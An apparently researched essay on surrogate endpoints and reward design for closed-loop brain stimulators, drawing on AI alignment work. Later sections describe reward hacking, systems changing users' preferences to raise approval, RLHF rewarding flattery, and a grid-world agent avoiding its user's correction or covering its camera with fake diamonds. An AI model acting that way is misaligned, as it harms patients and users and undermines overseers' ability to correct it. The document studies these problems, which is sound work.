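Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate (the indirect effect) and how much does not (the direct effect), whereas Prentice's fourth condition only tests whether the surrogate accounts for the whole effect. The estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify, mainly that nothing unmeasured influences both surrogate and outcome. They can also be sensitive to the choice of analysis. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used data from a trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab to estimate how much of its effect on cognition passed through amyloid, the protein it targets. The indirect effect was near zero, as expected for a drug that had shown no benefit, but the confidence intervals were up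 to 17 times wider under some reasonable analyses of the trial than under others.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Drugs could suppress these beats, which served as the surrogate, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would improve survival. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour, and the investigators randomly assigned only those whose extra beats one of the trial drugs had already suppressed.

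They stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. The deaths over an average of ten months were as follows.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 26 |

Journal Watch (1991) reports total deaths of 8.3% among patients on the drugs and 3.5% among those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for ordinary side effects would have had no warning.

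CAST did not establish why the surrogate failed. The extra beats may have accompanied the risk of death without causing it, or they may have contributed to it while the drugs did greater harm in another way. The trial also did not show that the drugs are harmful for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have overextended the result to heart conditions the trial did not study. A stimulator is unlikely to be as lethal as these drugs were in these patients. But the selection in CAST resembles tuning by biomarker, because the trial tested a drug in a patient only if the patient's marker had already responded to it.

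### Why a validated surrogate can fail under an optimizer

Validation of a surrogate covers only the treatments studied. Buyse and colleagues separate two questions: whether patients with a better surrogate do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In breast cancer, patients with no tumour left after drug treatment had less than half the hazard of relapse or another serious event. Yet across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this marker explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

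The second relation can also weaken as treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, when only one family of drugs was available as a second treatment, effects on how long the disease took to progress explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later, larger set of trials, they explained 46%.

Each pulse pattern is in effect a new treatment, so the clinic needs to try several and see whether those that lower beta more also help the patient more. Knowing that the patient moves better on low-beta days is not enough. Even after this test, a learning controller could still arrive at something like pattern B, because it will not pick its next pattern at random from a similar set.

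A very high correlation offers no protection. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example that transfers easily to an implant. Let $S$ be the score computed from the signal and $Y$ the patient's condition, with higher values better for both:

$$S = A + \alpha X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \text{noise}$$

Here $A$ is 1 when the device stimulates and 0 when it does not. $X$ could be 1 on the patient's good days and 0 on bad ones. Each is 1 half of the time, independently of the other, and both noise terms have variance 1. The correlation between score and condition is

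$$\frac{\alpha^2-1}{\alpha^2+5}$$

which is 0.94 when $\alpha$ is 10. All of that agreement comes from good and bad days, which the device does not control. Every time it stimulates, the score rises by 1 and the patient gets worse by 1, so a controller that maximizes the score will stimulate constantly.

Another of their examples applies to devices that must save energy. Suppose stimulation always helps both the signal and the patient, but by different amounts at different times. In the morning it improves the signal by 5 and the patient by 1, and in the evening it improves each by 3. (The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the example.) A controller with only enough power to stimulate at one of these times will choose the morning, because the signal improves more then, and the patient will gain 1 point. Choosing at random would gain the patient 2 points on average, and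 choosing by the patient's benefit would gain 3. The controller does worse than chance even though every pulse helps the patient and the signal correctly shows an improvement.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) include this problem in their definition of reward hacking. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, the "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives worse results on the true goal than the base policy did. They found reward hacking in four simulated tasks, including blood glucose control. In each, the correlation held under the base policy and broke down under optimization.

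Pattern B would count as hacking if the base policy were pattern A, which a clinician might have chosen, but not if it were no stimulation, because pattern B left the patient no worse off than that. Standard care seems the fairer comparison for anyone who already has a working stimulator.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) assesses the risk that a treatment is harmful even though its effect on the surrogate looks good. It considers an older study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a newer study of the treatment that measured only the surrogate. The calculation requires assumptions about how much of the relationship between surrogate and outcome carries over from the older study, and nobody knows how much would carry over with a controller that generates its own stimulation patterns.

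### Applying the tests to epileptic discharges

Epilepsy is a harder case than it looks, because an implant may record several things as abnormal activity. A full seizure discharge is the illness itself. Brief discharges between seizures may help cause seizures, or may only be a sign of irritable tissue. The number of detections is an even less direct measure of the illness, since it depends on the detector's settings.

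A reward for fewer full seizure discharges is therefore much safer than a reward for fewer detections. The main question with full discharges is whether the recording is accurate, which a clinician can check by reading the raw trace or running a different detector on it. If the reward is for less activity between seizures, the clinic needs to know whether the person also has fewer seizures. It could check whether the number of brief discharges still rises and falls with the number of seizures after a change of drugs.

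The other tests are slow in epilepsy because a week is too short to tell whether a new setting works for someone who has two seizures a month. Seizures also fell in the unstimulated group of the main RNS trial, so one person's improvement after the stimulator is switched on is weak evidence that it works.

Stopping stimulation is risky, and the result is hard to interpret. If the benefit of RNS comes partly from slow changes in the network, seizures might stay away for weeks after the device is switched off. They might also stay away because the stimulation had never made any difference. A quick return of seizures would be clearer evidence that the device had been working, but those seizures could injure the patient. People also miss some of their own seizures, particularly during sleep, so when a diary disagrees with the implant, the diary may be wrong.

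### Does beta cause slowness?

Although beta is a popular biomarker, it correlates only weakly with symptoms across patients. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond beta rhythms*, counted 17 significant and 22 non-significant correlations in earlier work, where the typical study had 13 patients. They then pooled recordings from 119 patients in five datasets. The usual 13 to 30 Hz band did not correlate significantly with motor symptoms, and only its lower part, from 13 to 20 Hz, showed a significant correlation, of 0.26. This accounts for about 7% of the variation, less than half of what Koeglsperger and colleagues report. A new study would need about 116 patients to detect it reliably.

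For a controller, comparisons within patients matter more than comparisons between patients. Parkinson's disease usually affects one side of the body more than the other. Gerster and colleagues found that the broad background activity beneath the peaks was higher in the worse-affected half of the brain, but beta was not. However, comparing two sides at one moment does not show how one side changes through the day.

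They also note that most earlier studies measured relative beta, meaning beta as a share of total power. Levodopa raises slower theta activity (4 to 9 Hz), which lowers relative beta even if beta itself has not changed. A controller rewarded for low relative beta could earn its reward by raising theta.

To find out whether beta *causes* slowness, researchers have to change beta and measure movement. In *Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in the Beta Frequency Range*, Werner, Schnitzler and Hirschmann (2025) tried to raise beta by stimulating 14 patients at frequencies between 10 and 30 Hz, five seconds on and three off, while the patients tapped a finger as fast as they could. Beta rose in the motor cortex on the stimulated side, and tapping slowed by an average of 6.67 taps a minute. Patients whose beta shifted more also slowed more. The extra beta stayed near 15 Hz whatever the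 stimulation frequency and outlasted the pulses by about 400 milliseconds, so it was probably not an artefact. But the effect was small, and Werner and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could have produced both changes. They also did not record from the subthalamic nucleus, where most implants measure beta.

Neurofeedback can lower beta without any stimulation. In *Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor*, He, Mostofi and colleagues (2020) showed 12 patients a basketball that dropped whenever their beta was high, and asked them to keep the ball up. The patients cut the time they spent in beta bursts from 22.4% to 17.4%, and their reaction time to a pinch cue then fell from 511 to 487 milliseconds. The study had no sham version of the task, and the researchers had suggested imagining a hand movement. This imagined movement could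 again be a shared cause, lowering beta and preparing the hand at the same time.

Other neurofeedback experiments make it less likely that this explanation is complete. In *Beta band oscillations in motor cortex reflect neural population signals*, monkeys used different strategies to raise and lower beta, yet the beta level still had a consistent effect on when they started to move. *Opportunities and challenges for deep brain stimulation electrode-guided neurofeedback* reports that patients turned their hands back and forth 9% faster after training, but calls the effect on symptoms less clear.

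The timing of stimulation matters too. Hoang and colleagues describe an early trial in which movement improved significantly when high beta triggered the pulses, but not when the pulses came at random. This suggests that periods of high beta are good times to stimulate, but it doesn't establish that beta itself causes the harm.

The strongest evidence against beta as a cause comes from rats. In *Beta Frequency Oscillations in the Subthalamic Nucleus Are Not Sufficient*, Swan, Schulte and colleagues (2019) designed bursts of pulses to imitate the firing of neurons in Parkinson's disease. For one pattern, they used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines the best candidates, to find the pulse sequence that produced the most beta in a simulated brain. The bursting patterns raised beta in healthy rats more than plain low-frequency stimulation did, but the researchers detected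 no slowing on a range of movement tests. An optimizer therefore helped to produce stimulation that changed the biomarker with no detected effect on the symptom, although this stimulation raised beta and treatment aims to lower it.

With only three to nine rats for each pattern and test, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Werner's patients. A healthy circuit may also tolerate extra beta better than a diseased one. Swan and colleagues cite an older experiment that is harder to dismiss. Rats given a drug that blocks dopamine slowed at once, but beta in their cortex did not rise until the fourth day. Slowness can evidently begin without raised beta, at least in the cortex.

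Together, these findings suggest that beta contributes a little to slowness in people with Parkinson's disease, but much of it has other causes. A drop in beta is therefore a reasonable sign of benefit when an established treatment produces it, but much weaker evidence when an untried stimulation pattern does, because that pattern may leave the other causes untouched. The reaching trial by He and colleagues, in which beta bursts became shorter but movement did not improve, is consistent with this.

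### Tremor

Beta fails most of these tests for tremor. *Tremor Reduction by Deep Brain Stimulation Is Associated With Gamma Power Suppression* reports a dose test in 15 hemispheres. As researchers raised the voltage, tremor fell to about half its original strength with no matching fall in beta. *Subthalamic high-beta oscillation informs the outcome of deep brain stimulation* found that patients with more high-frequency beta before treatment gained more relief from slowness and rigidity (a correlation of 0.549), but it found no significant relation between high-frequency beta and relief from tremor.

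Lower beta can even accompany worse symptoms, because beta in the subthalamic nucleus falls while a tremor continues. In the basketball experiment, five patients had tremor during the recordings. When they tried to lower their beta, the tremor grew stronger in tests of seven of the nine hemispheres.

A controller rewarded for low beta would therefore score a bout of tremor as an improvement. A threshold device reduces stimulation when beta is low, so it may withdraw treatment just as tremor begins. He, Mostofi and colleagues cite work in which tremor came back in one in five patients when high beta alone switched the stimulation on. For someone whose main complaint is tremor, a designer should choose another signal or measure the tremor itself.

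### What the tests cannot settle

In the basketball experiment, the same change in beta went with quicker reactions and stronger tremor, so there may be no single answer to whether it was treatment or tampering. Someone has to decide which symptom the device is for, and the patient may reasonably weigh the two symptoms differently from the designer.

Opposing effects on a single symptom can also mask each other. Suppose a controller lowers beta and the patient's slowness does not change. Perhaps beta never affected that patient's slowness, or perhaps lowering beta improved it by 3 points while the current worsened it by 3 points by spreading to a neighbouring structure. The designer should abandon the signal in the first case, but in the second should keep it and change where or how the device stimulates. Measurements under that one stimulation pattern cannot distinguish the two cases. Lowering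 beta another way might, but it would have side effects of its own.

Sometimes a good result looks like tampering. Parkinson's disease gets worse over the years, so a patient whose beta falls and whose symptoms stay the same may be doing better than they would without the device. Without a comparison, the patient's record looks the same as one from a controller that changed only the signal.

If stimulation removes one abnormal rhythm, another part of the brain circuit may compensate. The symptom could then stay steady for weeks and get briefly worse when the device stops. This rebound might mean the stimulation had been working, or that the brain had grown used to it.

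Doctors and patients also compensate. Subthalamic DBS often allows people to take less medication. If a patient's beta falls and their movement stays the same on half the levodopa, they have benefited a good deal, but a record of only beta and movement would make it look as if the stimulation hadn't helped. Buyse and colleagues describe a similar problem in cancer care, where doctors treat patients more aggressively after a poor result on the surrogate. This can even out survival between two treatments, although the surrogate does affect survival. The record should therefore include the medication dose and the date of every change, alongside the signal and the symptom.

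## Rewards taken from mood, craving or approval

A Parkinson's clinic can check a drop in the signal against something other than the patient's opinion, such as finger-tapping speed. Fewer such checks exist for depression, obsessions and cravings, because treatment is mostly meant to change how the person feels. It is therefore harder to notice when a controller rewarded for good mood ratings, or for brain activity that tracks them, has raised its score by changing the person's judgement.

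The psychiatric implants described below do not learn from a reward. The closed-loop ones, like RNS for epilepsy, deliver a preset burst when they detect a preset pattern. These implants still show which signals a learning controller might use and how well those signals track the illness.

### Stimulation triggered by low mood

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 36-year-old woman whose depression had begun in childhood and had not responded to drugs or electroconvulsive therapy. Surgeons first implanted ten temporary electrodes in her brain, and for ten days she rated her symptoms while the researchers recorded her brain activity and stimulated different sites. Gamma power in the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion, distinguished her worse periods from her better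 ones with 77% accuracy. Stimulating the ventral striatum and the fibres beside it gave the most consistent relief.

She then received an RNS device with one lead in the amygdala and one in the ventral striatum. When gamma activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold, the device sent six seconds of pulses to the ventral striatum. Her own daily rating of depression dropped from 77 to 23 by the morning after the device was turned on. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

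Her lasting improvement suggests that the pulses treated the depression rather than only making her feel better for a while. Some evidence also suggests that amygdala gamma does not simply fall whenever the current is on. In five test sessions with both recordings and ratings, gamma fell in the two where her symptoms improved and not in the other three. But five sessions are very few, and some of those three used different stimulation or began when she had few symptoms.

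The pulses were too weak for her to feel, which makes it less likely that she was reacting to a pleasant sensation. When the researchers doubled the current or changed contacts, she noticed the stimulation and on some trials responded less well. The contacts that helped most were also the ones she preferred, and she found their effect "pleasurable/energizing". A controller trained on ratings taken a few minutes after each burst could not detect when a patient's pleasant setting differed from the therapeutic one.

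A single mood score can also hide which symptom has changed. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that stimulating different sites in this patient reduced anxiety, raised energy or restored pleasure. One of her daily questionnaires covered sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy. A controller rewarded for the total score could improve it by making her more energetic without making her any less sad or guilty.

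All these outcomes relied on the patient's own reports, and her clinicians sometimes knew which settings she was on. Unblinded results in depression have misled researchers before. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes a DBS study in which more than 80% of patients responded after six months of stimulation that they knew they were getting. Two later large trials stopped early because interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and control. Those trials did not personalize the target and trigger as Scangos and colleagues did, so they don't refute the approach, but they are a reason to want a blinded trial before using such ratings to train a controller.

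### Craving

Work on craving began with mice. In *Closing the loop on impulsivity via nucleus accumbens delta-band activity*, Wu, Miller and colleagues gave six mice an hour's access to high-fat food each day until they binged on it. The researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Delta power, the strength of slow activity between 1 and 4 Hz, peaked about a second before a mouse began to eat the high-fat food, but did not rise before it ate ordinary chow.

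The researchers then delivered ten seconds of stimulation whenever delta power rose 20% above its usual level, and the mice ate less fat. They also ate less when stimulation was continuous, and when a person watching by video triggered the bursts. The same number of bursts at random times had no significant effect, so the timing evidently mattered.

The detector correctly detected 124 of 179 approaches to the fat, but it also triggered 685 times when no mouse was approaching. By those counts, about 85% of the bursts were false alarms, although the paper's discussion gives the share as about a quarter. Delta may mark a broader state of anticipation that includes wanting food. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise in one person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who was expecting to win money during a task in the operating room. They recorded this person's signal but did not use it to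 trigger stimulation.

*Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) used a similar trigger in two women with binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Before surgery, a psychiatrist helped each woman learn to recognize when she was losing control of her eating. The researchers later provoked such an episode in each woman with upsetting material and a buffet of her favourite foods. In the two seconds before a bite during the episode, accumbens power between 2 and 8 Hz rose by 2.4 decibels in one woman and 5.6 in the other. Before bites of an ordinary meal, it rose by 0.6 and 0.3 decibels.

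After six months of stimulation triggered by this activity, the women reported 80% and 87% fewer episodes. They had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms without following a diet plan, and one no longer met the criteria for the disorder. There was no control group, but the weight loss is consistent with the women's reports and doesn't depend on them. It doesn't establish that they regained control, because a general loss of appetite would also cause weight loss.

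The same delta activity occurs in normal sleep, so Shivacharan and colleagues allowed stimulation only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. A learning controller rewarded for keeping delta low day and night could earn more reward by disturbing the person's sleep. Such a controller might also reduce the person's interest in things other than food. Continuous stimulation made the mice spend less time with a young mouse. Stimulation triggered by delta had no significant effect, but six mice are too few to rule out a smaller one. A controller that learned to suppress delta as far as possible might stimulate almost continuously.

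### Compulsions, and signals that only track recovery

*Responsive deep brain stimulation guided by ventral striatal electrophysiology of obsession* (Nho, Rolle and colleagues, 2024) describes the treatment of one person with OCD and epilepsy. Slow activity in the ventral striatum accompanied her obsessions, and when the implant detected this activity, it delivered bursts of stimulation to the same region. Her obsessions and compulsions improved quickly, and the improvement lasted.

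Studies like this are rare. In *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to February 2024 and included only five studies, none of which treated more than five patients. One study treated two men with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by stimulating the amygdala when its theta power rose, and met its criterion for improvement.

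Other researchers have found signals that track the illness but do not control the stimulation. In 2023, Alagapan and colleagues reported on ten people with severe depression who received DBS near the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. Nine responded within 24 weeks and seven reached remission. In the six with usable recordings, the researchers used a machine learning model to find a pattern of cingulate activity that distinguished illness from stable recovery. The pattern differed from the brief effects of the stimulation, which makes it more credible as a sign of recovery.

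*Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* (2024) followed 12 people with OCD. The researchers developed their model on five participants and tested it on the other seven. *Disrupted neural rhythms predict response in deep brain stimulation for OCD* (2024) reports that activity in the ventral striatum followed a strong and predictable daily rhythm when symptoms were severe. The rhythm became much weaker only in people who improved. Both groups were receiving DBS, so stimulation alone was not enough to change the signal.

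That is good evidence for using the rhythm to monitor patients, but it does not show that the rhythm is safe to use as a reward, because nobody in that study was searching for stimulation that would weaken it. A controller rewarded for weakening the rhythm might do so by waking the person at irregular hours or by stimulating at irregular times of day.

The table compares these signals. The third column gives the state of the signal when symptoms are worse.

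| Source | Condition and people | Signal when symptoms are worse | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scangos and colleagues | Depression, 1 | Higher gamma in the amygdala | Triggers stimulation |
| Langbein and colleagues | Depression and OCD, 1 | Lower gamma in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, near the ventral striatum | Tracks depression |
| Alagapan and colleagues | Depression, 6 with recordings | A different pattern across several frequencies in the cingulate | Tracks recovery |
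| Nho and colleagues (2024) | OCD, 1 | More activity below 15 Hz in the ventral striatum | Triggers stimulation |
| Langbein and colleagues | OCD, 1 of 5 studied | Lower delta in the ventral striatum | Tracks symptoms |
| *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* | OCD, 12 | A stronger daily rhythm in the ventral striatum | Tracks recovery |
| Langbein and colleagues | PTSD, 2 | Higher theta in the amygdala | Triggers stimulation |
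| Shivacharan and colleagues | Binge eating, 2 | Higher 2–8 Hz power in the accumbens | Triggers stimulation |

The same kind of brain activity can accompany worse symptoms in one patient and milder symptoms in another. High gamma activity in the amygdala accompanied worse depression in one patient, while high gamma activity in the bed nucleus accompanied better mood in another. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* likewise reports that in three people with depression, more high-frequency activity across the prefrontal cortex went with milder symptoms. Even when two patients both had OCD and the recordings came from the ventral striatum, slow activity rose with obsessions in one and fell as symptoms worsened in the other. A reward copied from one patient to the next could therefore train a controller to make the second patient worse.

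Stimulation may affect even a signal recorded away from the stimulated site. *Human orbitofrontal neural activity* (Nho, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that low-gamma activity in part of the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rose with OCD distress. Stimulating targets deep in the brain lowered both the activity and the distress. Artefact is less likely to explain the change because the recording site was in another region. But the stimulation still reached the signal through the brain's connections, and a controller's stimulation would reach it the same way.

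### When stimulation is rewarding in itself

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Routtenberg and Lindy found in 1965 that some rats would keep pressing even when it meant going without the food they needed. These experiments are the classic evidence that an electrode can drive behaviour without meeting any need. People have sometimes responded similarly.

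Portenoy and colleagues described one such case in 1986. A woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain could adjust the stimulation herself, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and the finger she used to turn the dial developed a sore. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. A controller rewarded for her use of the stimulator would have received its highest rewards on her worst days.

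Synofzik and colleagues discussed a milder case in 2012. A man with OCD and severe anxiety had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage during a visit, he became happier, until he described the feeling as too much. He agreed to a lower setting that controlled his symptoms, but later asked for a little more so that he could be happier in the coming weeks. His doctor refused. Unlike the woman with the dial, he could explain calmly what he wanted, which makes it harder to dismiss his request as not reflecting his real preferences. But a controller that treated each request for more as a sign of benefit would have raised the voltage whether or not the request reflected what he really wanted.

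These cases are rare, and neither device was programmed to raise a score. They show only that stimulation *can* be strongly rewarding whether or not it helps the patient. For most patients, pleasant settings may be few, weak or hard to find, though a wider search is more likely to find them.

Neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. In one experiment, stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but their facial reactions to sweet food did not suggest that they enjoyed it more. The woman with the dial may have been in a similar state, since she kept seeking the stimulation while asking others to take it away. But she also described pleasant sensations, and it is hard to be sure from one case.

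The distinction between wanting and liking matters when designing a reward. Requests for stimulation mostly measure wanting, while a rating of how pleasant a moment feels is closer to liking. Neither measures whether the person is glad, on reflection, to live this way. The slow accumbens activity that Wu and colleagues recorded appears during anticipation, so it is probably closer to wanting. Lowering it makes sense for someone who hates their cravings, but it could be the wrong treatment for someone whose depression has left them wanting nothing.

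Wu and colleagues also tested whether their stimulation was rewarding in itself. They let the mice choose where to spend their time, with continuous stimulation in one place, and the mice neither sought nor avoided that place. This is some reassurance that the stimulation did not reduce their fat intake by giving them pleasure instead. The result applies to one site and one current in six animals, and a controller that could change the site or the current would need a new test.

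### Which judgement should count?

Suppose an elated patient asks for a setting they would have refused the day before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to describe this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a system with one fixed reward function $R$. The paper instead uses a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

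In their main example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob does not want this, and the first exposure scores −100. But it makes him value such material, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so the system gains by converting him. He approves of the result, although he would have objected at the start.

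With $\theta_0$ for the person's state at the start, $\theta_t$ for their state at time $t$ and $\theta_H$ for their state at the end, three ways of scoring a treatment are

$$U_{\text{before}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}, \qquad U_{\text{during}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{after}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

Each sum runs over everything that happens during treatment. The three differ only in whose judgement they apply to it.

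A hypothetical stimulator with three settings shows how much that choice can matter. The patient values a day on each setting differently in their usual state than in the state the strongest setting produces.

| Setting for the day | Value to the usual self | Value to the elated self |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | −5 |
| Moderate | 5 | 2 |
| Strong | −2 | 10 |

A day on the strong setting makes the patient elated from the next morning, and a day on either of the other two settings restores their usual judgement.

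If the reward uses the patient's judgement from before treatment, the controller will always choose the moderate setting. If it uses the patient's judgement on each day, the choice depends on how many days of reward the controller is trained to maximise. Over two days the moderate setting scores 10 and the strong one 8, but over three days the moderate setting scores 15 and the strong one 18. If it uses the patient's judgement afterwards, the controller will choose the strong setting even for a single day, because the elated patient rates that day 10 in retrospect.

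Relying on the patient's judgement before treatment has two weaknesses. First, if staff set up the reward on a day when the patient is already elated, the controller will keep them elated permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Second, depression affects judgement. A patient who is certain that nothing can help may score every treatment near zero, and would value one only after it had worked.

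Judging afterwards solves that problem for a treatment that works, but it gives the controller the strongest incentive to change the patient's standards. Asking the patient with the stimulation off removes the direct effect of the pulses, but if the depression then returns, the illness may distort the answer.

Carroll and colleagues consider five other objectives. Applied to a stimulator, they would work roughly as follows:

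- **Use the judgement the person would have had without the device.** For depression that has lasted since childhood, this would probably be the judgement of someone still depressed.
- **Forbid any change to that natural course.** This would rule out euphoria, but also recovery from hopelessness.
- **Look only one step ahead.** The controller could not plan a gradual change in the person, but it could still choose a pulse that feels good immediately.
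- **Choose one state whose judgement always counts.** For someone whose depression comes and goes, this could be their judgement during an earlier healthy period. Somebody still has to make that choice and defend it.
- **Require every possible version of the person to prefer the treatment to none.** Among the policies that pass, choose one that no alternative could improve for one version without making it worse for another.

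The last option allows only inaction in many of their examples, but it is more permissive in the invented case. A controller could use the strong setting five days a week and the moderate setting on the other two. The usual self would value that week at $2\times5-5\times2=0$, no worse than having the device off, and the elated self would much prefer it. The policy therefore passes, even though the patient spends most of the week in a state they would normally reject.

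This result comes from comparing each policy with no treatment. If the designer compares each policy with the moderate setting instead, any day on the strong setting makes the usual self worse off, and only the moderate setting passes. The designer should use this second comparison for a person who already has a working treatment, but someone without one may have no such setting to compare with.

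Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples are toy models, and real people may change less sharply. But they also assume the designer knows exactly how every version of the person would judge every outcome, and those judgements still conflict, so more accurate brain recordings would not settle whose judgement should count. The patient and clinician have to decide this before the controller starts, and consent is part of that decision.

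### Using brain signals to train AI

Some AI researchers want to use neural signals as a measure of approval. Many AI models already learn from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this resembles the judgement afterwards, because people rate an answer once they have seen it. Training can then reward flattery or hiding information. A brain-computer interface might offer more detail than a choice between two answers, such as whether a person found an answer useful, funny or disturbing.

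*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting where 16 researchers and specialists discussed how neurotechnology could help align AI with human values. One of the six approaches they listed was to turn brain signals into a reward. In one version, many people would wear interfaces that measure their well-being, and developers would later use the recordings to design and train AI systems. In the other, an AI system would suggest possible actions to people and learn from their brain responses in real time.

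The workshop participants did not test either version. They ranked all six approaches, and the ones they expected to help most were also the ones they thought least feasible. The meeting was short and the organizers call their account preliminary, so it is a record of early ideas and provides little evidence for any of them.

AE Studio, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces, has suggested a related idea called reinforcement learning from neural feedback. The obvious objection is wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly without achieving what it is supposed to reflect. AE Studio's researchers largely accepted this objection. They replied that neural signals could show more accurately what people intend, but that a system could also use the extra information to trick its evaluators. They think this already happens to a lesser extent, and that both current and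 future training methods will have to deal with it.

They also argued that a company that doesn't depend on profits from these devices is better able to develop them carefully. That might affect which products it builds and how fast, but good intentions don't change what training rewards, so the company could still train a system that scores better by misleading people.

All these proposals need only an interface that *reads* from the brain. Training a general AI model on approval signals from an interface that can also stimulate has been proposed but not deployed. The closest existing work is much narrower. Humaidan and colleagues' TMS controller and Moure and colleagues' visual cortex system both used recorded responses to choose stimulation, but neither taught an AI model what people value.

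If an interface can only read brain activity, an AI system has to influence approval through what it shows people, as a social media feed does. With an interface that also stimulates the brain, training could raise approval more directly.

The effect depends partly on whether the pulse pushes scores to the top of the scale. Suppose that, based on people's brain responses, a good plan scores 6 out of 10 and a bad plan scores 2, and a pulse adds 3 to either. Training would favour using the pulse, but the good plan would still score higher, 9 to 5. If the pulse added 8, both plans would reach the maximum of 10. The reward would no longer distinguish between them, so if bad plans were easier to produce, training would not discourage them.

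The harm could also spread beyond people with implants. Developers often use human feedback to train a model that predicts approval, then use its predictions to train an AI system for everyone. If stimulation had raised the approval scores, the approval model could learn to predict high approval for plans that people without an implant would reject. Checking the model would require judgements from people the system could not have stimulated.

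## Removing the controller's incentive to tamper

Checking a reward against people whom the system could not have stimulated catches tampering only after training has rewarded it. AI safety researchers have also looked for ways to train a system so that tampering brings no reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a capable enough system to get around most defences. A brain stimulator's reward process can't be isolated, because the reward comes from the tissue that the treatment has to reach.

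The invented patterns A and B can test these ideas. Pattern A lowers both the signal and the symptom from 10 to 8, while pattern B lowers the signal to 7 but leaves the symptom at 10. A useful safeguard would make the controller settle on A.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

A system that can alter its own reward function may gain by making the function more generous. Jürgen Schmidhuber's remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), is to score every predicted future with the function in force now. At step $k$, the system stops maximizing the first of these sums and maximizes the second:

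$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k)$$

Changing the function tomorrow then earns nothing today.

Whether people can correct the system later depends partly on how it plans. In the grid world where the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, a visit to the user corrects it. If the system takes into account that its later actions will follow the corrected function, its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. An implant should plan in the second way, so that training never favours behaviour that keeps a clinician from changing a threshold. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common training method, may do this naturally.

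Most published stimulator rewards already have a fixed formula. In the Duke reward, for example, no pulse can change the threshold or the energy weight. But a fixed formula does not protect against corrupted input. Pattern B scores −7 under today's function and every later copy of it, which is still higher than pattern A's −8.

Freezing the reward function is harder when the reward is the patient's judgement. The designer would need a copy of the patient's present standards that could score future events, and the nearest thing is a model fitted to past ratings. The method also assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the system's actions. A program on a chip can meet that condition, but a patient's standards can't, because they also influence what the patient does.

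### Rewarding an estimate instead of a reading

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the system's own model infers about the world, rather than directly on the latest observation. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the grid world in which the system can stick fake diamonds over its camera's view. A fifth sticker clears the view again, so a model trained to predict future images does better if it tracks the real diamonds. A reward computed from that model's estimate can then count only real diamonds.

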